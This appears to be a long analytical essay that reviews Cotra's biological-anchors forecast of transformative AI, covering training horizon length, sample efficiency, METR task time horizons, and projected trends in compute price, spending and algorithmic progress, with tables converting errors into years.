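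Shah questioned the proposal to scan a brain, simulate it roughly, and search by trial and error for the details that make the simulation work. He estimated that the same search for a worm with 302 neurons would cost about $3, yet as far as he knew, nobody had a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah replied that a task 100 times harder would still cost only $300. Kokotajlo already thought this proposal was the least likely of the five to succeed, but still gave it better than even odds.

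Another reviewer complained that numbers like 100 million calls to a model sound big, but nobody knows what abilities they would produce. This is a fair criticism, and Kokotajlo accepted that he had mostly described the projects and left readers to draw the conclusion. His 90% is an intuition. Still, it gives people who believe in long horizons some reason to say what would be missing even after a trillionfold increase.

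Cotra herself moved towards short horizons in 2022, when she brought her median forecast forward to about 2040. She now gave significant weight to simply scaling up language models, with a horizon of about one second. This was because she thought a less capable AI would be enough. An AI that automates most machine learning research and engineering could speed up AI progress enough to produce the remaining capabilities, and it wouldn't have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, since programmers have already written a vast amount of code for it to learn from. She hadn't concluded that AI could learn long tasks efficiently, and wrote that she had seen little evidence of that in two years.

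A commenter doubted that this would speed things up so much, arguing that even small experiments often have to wait for computing power and that the results that impressed Cotra came mostly from simple techniques and massive computation. This objection applies to her new route to transformative AI, but it doesn't make a long training horizon any more likely.

### Does AI need more examples than people?

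Cotra's case for long horizons assumes that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. In the comments on his post, Karnofsky wrote that dangerous or transformative AI would probably need to be much more general than the systems of 2021, or at least learn from far fewer examples. The commenter he was answering tentatively agreed, but wondered whether a chatbot could make up for its lower quality by learning from millions of conversations a day.

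The commenter later wrote that they were confused about what the claim meant. GPT-3 could recall a name or fact that appeared once in its training data, so it learned these about as efficiently as a person does. They guessed that this worked only because recalling facts is part of predicting text, and that GPT-3 would still need a huge amount of extra data to learn a new skill.

Commenters had a similar argument under Cotra's 2022 update. One said that people outperform language models after only a few billion words' worth of text, at least 100 times less than the models get. The same commenter estimated that a person takes in 10¹⁵ bits through the senses by about age 30. Someone asked how, given that estimate, people could be more efficient than the models. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of at most about 20 bits each, or 6 × 10¹² bits, less than a hundredth of the human total.

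The first commenter replied that most of what people see is redundant, and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, shows there are limits to how much sight can help with language. Another person suggested that evolution had already done much of the training. The reply was that the genome holds far less information than a brain's synapses.

Whether people need more or less data than models depends on whether you count sensory input. Cotra's argument is about how many tries it takes to learn a new skill after general training, which counting bits doesn't settle. In both threads, people still need fewer tries than the models of the time.

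### What success at week-long tasks shows

METR's task time horizon measures what a finished model can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Despite the similar name, Cotra's horizon length describes how a model gets feedback during training. A model could learn almost entirely from one-second examples and still complete a week-long task.

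In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander notes that AI had got well past tasks that take people seconds and was approaching tasks that take a full day, and he concludes that this rules out the "seconds" anchor. This doesn't follow. That anchor is the claim that training with quick feedback would be enough if the model were big enough, and nobody has used close to 10³¹ FLOP on a training run. If models that learned mostly from quick feedback can do a day's work, that is evidence for short training horizons.

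Alexander is more convincing when he doubts that AI needs horizons of years. Most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and many employees probably do valuable work at an AI lab even though they leave within a year.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

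The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

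Even so, a working week is long enough to test the simplest version of the long-horizon view, in which a model must train on tasks as long as those it will do. At Cotra's ratio of computation to parameters, her formula gives about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for a trillion-parameter network with a 40-hour horizon, far more than anyone has used. Developers must have found a method that needs less computation, at least for the kind of work METR tests. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, or a few long examples may be enough. In 2021 a commenter tried to estimate how much skills carry over, based on how much training on text helps a model write code. The commenter calculated that general training reduced the computation needed for a long-horizon run by a factor of about 17, but called the calculation "super bogus".

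The computation needed for long examples still matters because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If the reward comes only at the end, one 40-hour attempt uses as much computation as 144,000 one-second examples. Adding one such attempt for every 144,000 short examples doubles the total computation, which may be feasible. If 1% of all examples had to be that long, the total would be about 1,400 times higher.

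*METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

How easily someone can check a task seems to matter more than how long the task takes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, the 50% reliability horizon will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts a 90% reliability horizon of only hours or days for the same tasks.

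Models' results are much weaker on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

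That part of the long-horizon argument still holds. It matters most for PASTA, which has to choose its research directions as well as carry them out, and less for the AI Cotra had in mind in 2022, which could do a lot by writing code and running experiments that a computer can check.

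## How fast computing, spending and algorithms would improve

The anchors only give an amount of computation. To turn it into a date, Cotra projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much a developer would pay for one training run, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Karnofsky gives no rates, so objections to the rates are mostly objections to Cotra's report.

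The product of the three trends is the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, uses the same product. A lab doubles its effective compute if it doubles its budget, pays half as much per operation, or finds an algorithm that needs half as many operations.

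### The three projections

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years for the next 50 years and then level off. From 2008 to 2018 it had halved every three to four years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for expecting a faster decline. The earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer than a decade and continued through more than one change of hardware, so she didn't want to assume the recent slowdown would last 50 years. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on the V100. She called her price figures the estimates in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she hadn't read the chip industry's forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert.

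Cotra projected that spending on a training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double about every two years to roughly $100 billion by 2040. She based the 2040 figure on how much a company could raise, and Hadshar sets out the steps in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The companies most likely to build a transformative model had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and they could probably borrow up to half of their value. Such a project might therefore spend hundreds of billions, with between a tenth and a half of that going on the final training run. In the long term, Cotra capped spending on the run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, by analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

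Cotra spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, was mostly about other kinds of software and largely predated the boom in neural networks.

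Cotra then lowered her estimated rate of algorithmic progress to a halving of the required compute every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't tune an algorithm on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also capped the total gain by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the short-horizon anchor, 1,000 for the medium and 10,000 for the long. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how she adjusted the rate, and that some readers would want to adjust it the other way.

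### Is computing the bottleneck?

The pace of improvement in computing, spending and algorithms matters only if computing is what holds AI back. Karnofsky himself said that it might not be, and that the forecast's dates might therefore be too early. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and, hardest of all, find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the key task.

The commenter who got Karnofsky to soften his wording on the bottleneck thought he had massively overstated the case that it might not be computing. The commenter argued that many different tasks would be transformative if AI could do them, some directly and others because they would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest. Something else, such as data or salaries, would have to hold up every one of these tasks for computing not to be the bottleneck. Karnofsky partly agreed.

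The commenter's argument about money is good, but a bigger budget doesn't provide a way to score work that is hard to check, so the doubt still applies to PASTA.

### Moore's Law and fixed rates

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's forecast came mostly from Moore's Law, here meaning the steady fall in the price of computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford the computing that any anchor calls for, however absurd the anchor. With Cotra's other settings unchanged, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is 34% if the price falls no further and 78% under her full projection.

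A commenter who disclosed being married to Cotra replied that these numbers are to be expected. The model spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude, so each one adds roughly 5 percentage points, and the gap between 34% and 78% reflects computing that is about seven orders of magnitude cheaper. That range is huge, and physics and ordinary engineering trends narrow it considerably.

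Both are right about the model, in which more than half of the probability of transformative AI by 2100 comes from cheaper computing. But Nostalgebraist's point matters only for late dates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says he never fully understood the objection, since every forecast has background assumptions, and he expects AI to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down. He gives Nostalgebraist more credit for noting in an aside that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

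The same issue affects Karnofsky's claim that computing would probably become cheap enough this century to reach even the most extreme anchors, a conclusion he said didn't depend on so many estimates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that it depends heavily on one estimate, the price of computing. Under Cotra's conservative settings, nobody comes close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's wording.

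A commenter there added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. On those trends, a factory that cost $17 billion in 2020 would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Someone replied that each new factory also makes far more chips, which has kept the cost per chip steady. But a company can't build a fraction of a factory, so rising factory costs are a real problem for a 50-year projection, though not for the next ten years.

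The more useful objection is that Cotra used single numbers for all three rates. She gave the anchors wide distributions, but the final forecast left out her uncertainty about growth. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident for this reason. He also thought algorithms were improving about twice as fast as Cotra assumed. His adjusted version, which also assumed that a smaller model would be enough, gave a median of 2036.

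*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also objects to single numbers but reaches the opposite conclusion about dates. It gives an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic, and concludes that the forecast should be both wider and later. A commenter pointed out that widening a distribution also makes early dates more likely, so the correction should raise the chance of AI by 2030.

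### The record so far

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's version of the model with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra's version. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her growth rates for spending and prices were fairly close. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which added a little to the growth. Her largest error by far was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she had expected.

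Other estimates also indicate that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was much too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI finds that it falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about sixfold a year.

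Alexander blames the choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings. The most advanced models left much more room for improvement. The benchmark explains most of the error, but not all. The classifier study, taken at face value, gives an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered that to 1.3-fold, which accounts for a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold on a logarithmic scale.

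Cotra's limits on the total gain from better algorithms also look too low. Algorithms that improve threefold a year improve by a factor of 100 in just over four years and by 1,000 in just over six. If progress on language models carries over to a transformative model, it had passed the short-horizon limit by early 2025 and has now nearly reached the medium-horizon one. Correcting the rate in her spreadsheet without raising the limits will still give a date that is too late.

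Cotra's spending forecast can be compared with those of superforecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar reports that their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that this figure would then double every 8.4 years. At that pace, no training run would cost $1 billion until about 2065. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, had already cost about $50 million. A commenter noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, around half of it in computing. Someone else defended the forecasters by pointing out that they had answered before ChatGPT came out.

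Cotra's $1 billion forecast is harder to score, because companies rarely publish what their largest runs cost. She lowered her own odds of it in 2022, after a fall in technology shares. Her forecast that budgets would keep growing fast, which matters most for later dates, was still much closer than the superforecasters'. They did better on algorithms, with a halving every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image classification. When Hadshar put all their answers into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly.

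Cotra's original estimate of the price of computing was too high. In 2022 she raised her projection for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost ten times what her original figures imply, because the A100 was two to three times more powerful than her reference chip, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity.

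### What the errors are worth in years

Alexander puts the gap between the largest models of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP, and human-level AI, at about 10³⁵, at twelve orders of magnitude. A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. It assumes effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020 and ignores the spread of the anchors and Cotra's limits on spending and algorithms. The last column gives the time effective compute would take to grow by the extra factor of roughly 600,000 that a one-week horizon requires.

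| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Time added by a one-week horizon in place of one second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 31 years | 15 years |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's rate, as Alexander gives it) | 22 years | 10 years |
| 8.3-fold (the same, with only algorithms corrected) | 13 years | 6 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 12 years | 6 years |

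The 2.4-fold annual rate is the product of spending that doubles every two years, computing prices that halve every 2.5 years and algorithms that improve 1.3-fold a year. Alexander's figure of 3.6 is probably an average that includes the faster growth in spending Cotra expected before 2025. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would cover the twelve orders of magnitude by 2051, very near Cotra's published median of 2052.

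Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress takes nine years off the 3.6-fold figure, and correcting everything else takes off about one more. This supports Alexander's main conclusion that one badly estimated number caused most of the error. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030.

The table gives less support to another of Alexander's claims, that the choice of horizon hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude. He contrasts it with algorithmic progress, which compounds, but compounding takes years to offset a factor that large. At 3.6-fold growth, a one-week horizon adds ten years, slightly more than the whole correction to algorithms removes. Faster growth cuts this to six years, which is still half of the twelve.

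Alexander is right, more narrowly, that dropping every anchor except the middle one barely moves the median, because the high and low anchors cancel out. That makes Cotra's average stable, but it doesn't help anyone who has evidence for a particular horizon and wants to know how that evidence changes the forecast date.

### Today's models in 2020 terms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

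This is less raw computation than Cotra expected. Her 2020 projections imply that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the lower price she projected in 2022, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $26 million, so these Claude models don't confirm her forecast of billion-dollar runs. They do support the diagnosis about algorithms, and Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

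Kaplan adds that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models took. If so, they have probably underestimated how efficient its algorithms are, because the models reached the same abilities with less computing than they assumed. That is a reason to take the sixfold estimate seriously alongside the threefold one.

To compare 10²⁶ operations with the anchors, we have to convert them into 2020 terms by multiplying by six years of algorithmic progress:

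- At threefold a year, the gain is about 700, and the run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is seven times the lifetime anchor's typical figure, but less than a hundredth of the 10³¹ that Cotra gives for the short-horizon anchor.
- At sixfold a year, the gain is about 47,000, and the run is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is half of Cotra's short-horizon figure, though still about 6,000 times less than the medium-horizon one.

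The conversion is rough, because nobody has checked that the savings would be equally large for a brain-sized model. Still, the short-horizon anchor remains mostly untested if the rate is threefold, while developers are close to testing it if the rate is sixfold. In the sixfold case, Cotra's weights would give roughly a 15% chance that a run of this size is already enough, made up of nearly all of the lifetime anchor's 5% and almost half of the short-horizon anchor's 20%.

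Lowering the compute requirement also gives an early date. If Cotra's 3.6-fold growth was right but a one-second horizon was enough, the requirement would fall to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and the simplified calculation would give 2033. Correcting growth and leaving the requirement at 10³⁵ gives almost the same date, 2032, so rapid progress can't by itself show which of her inputs was wrong. Direct measurements count against her growth rates, but there are none against her requirement. If both corrections are right, the date is about 2027.
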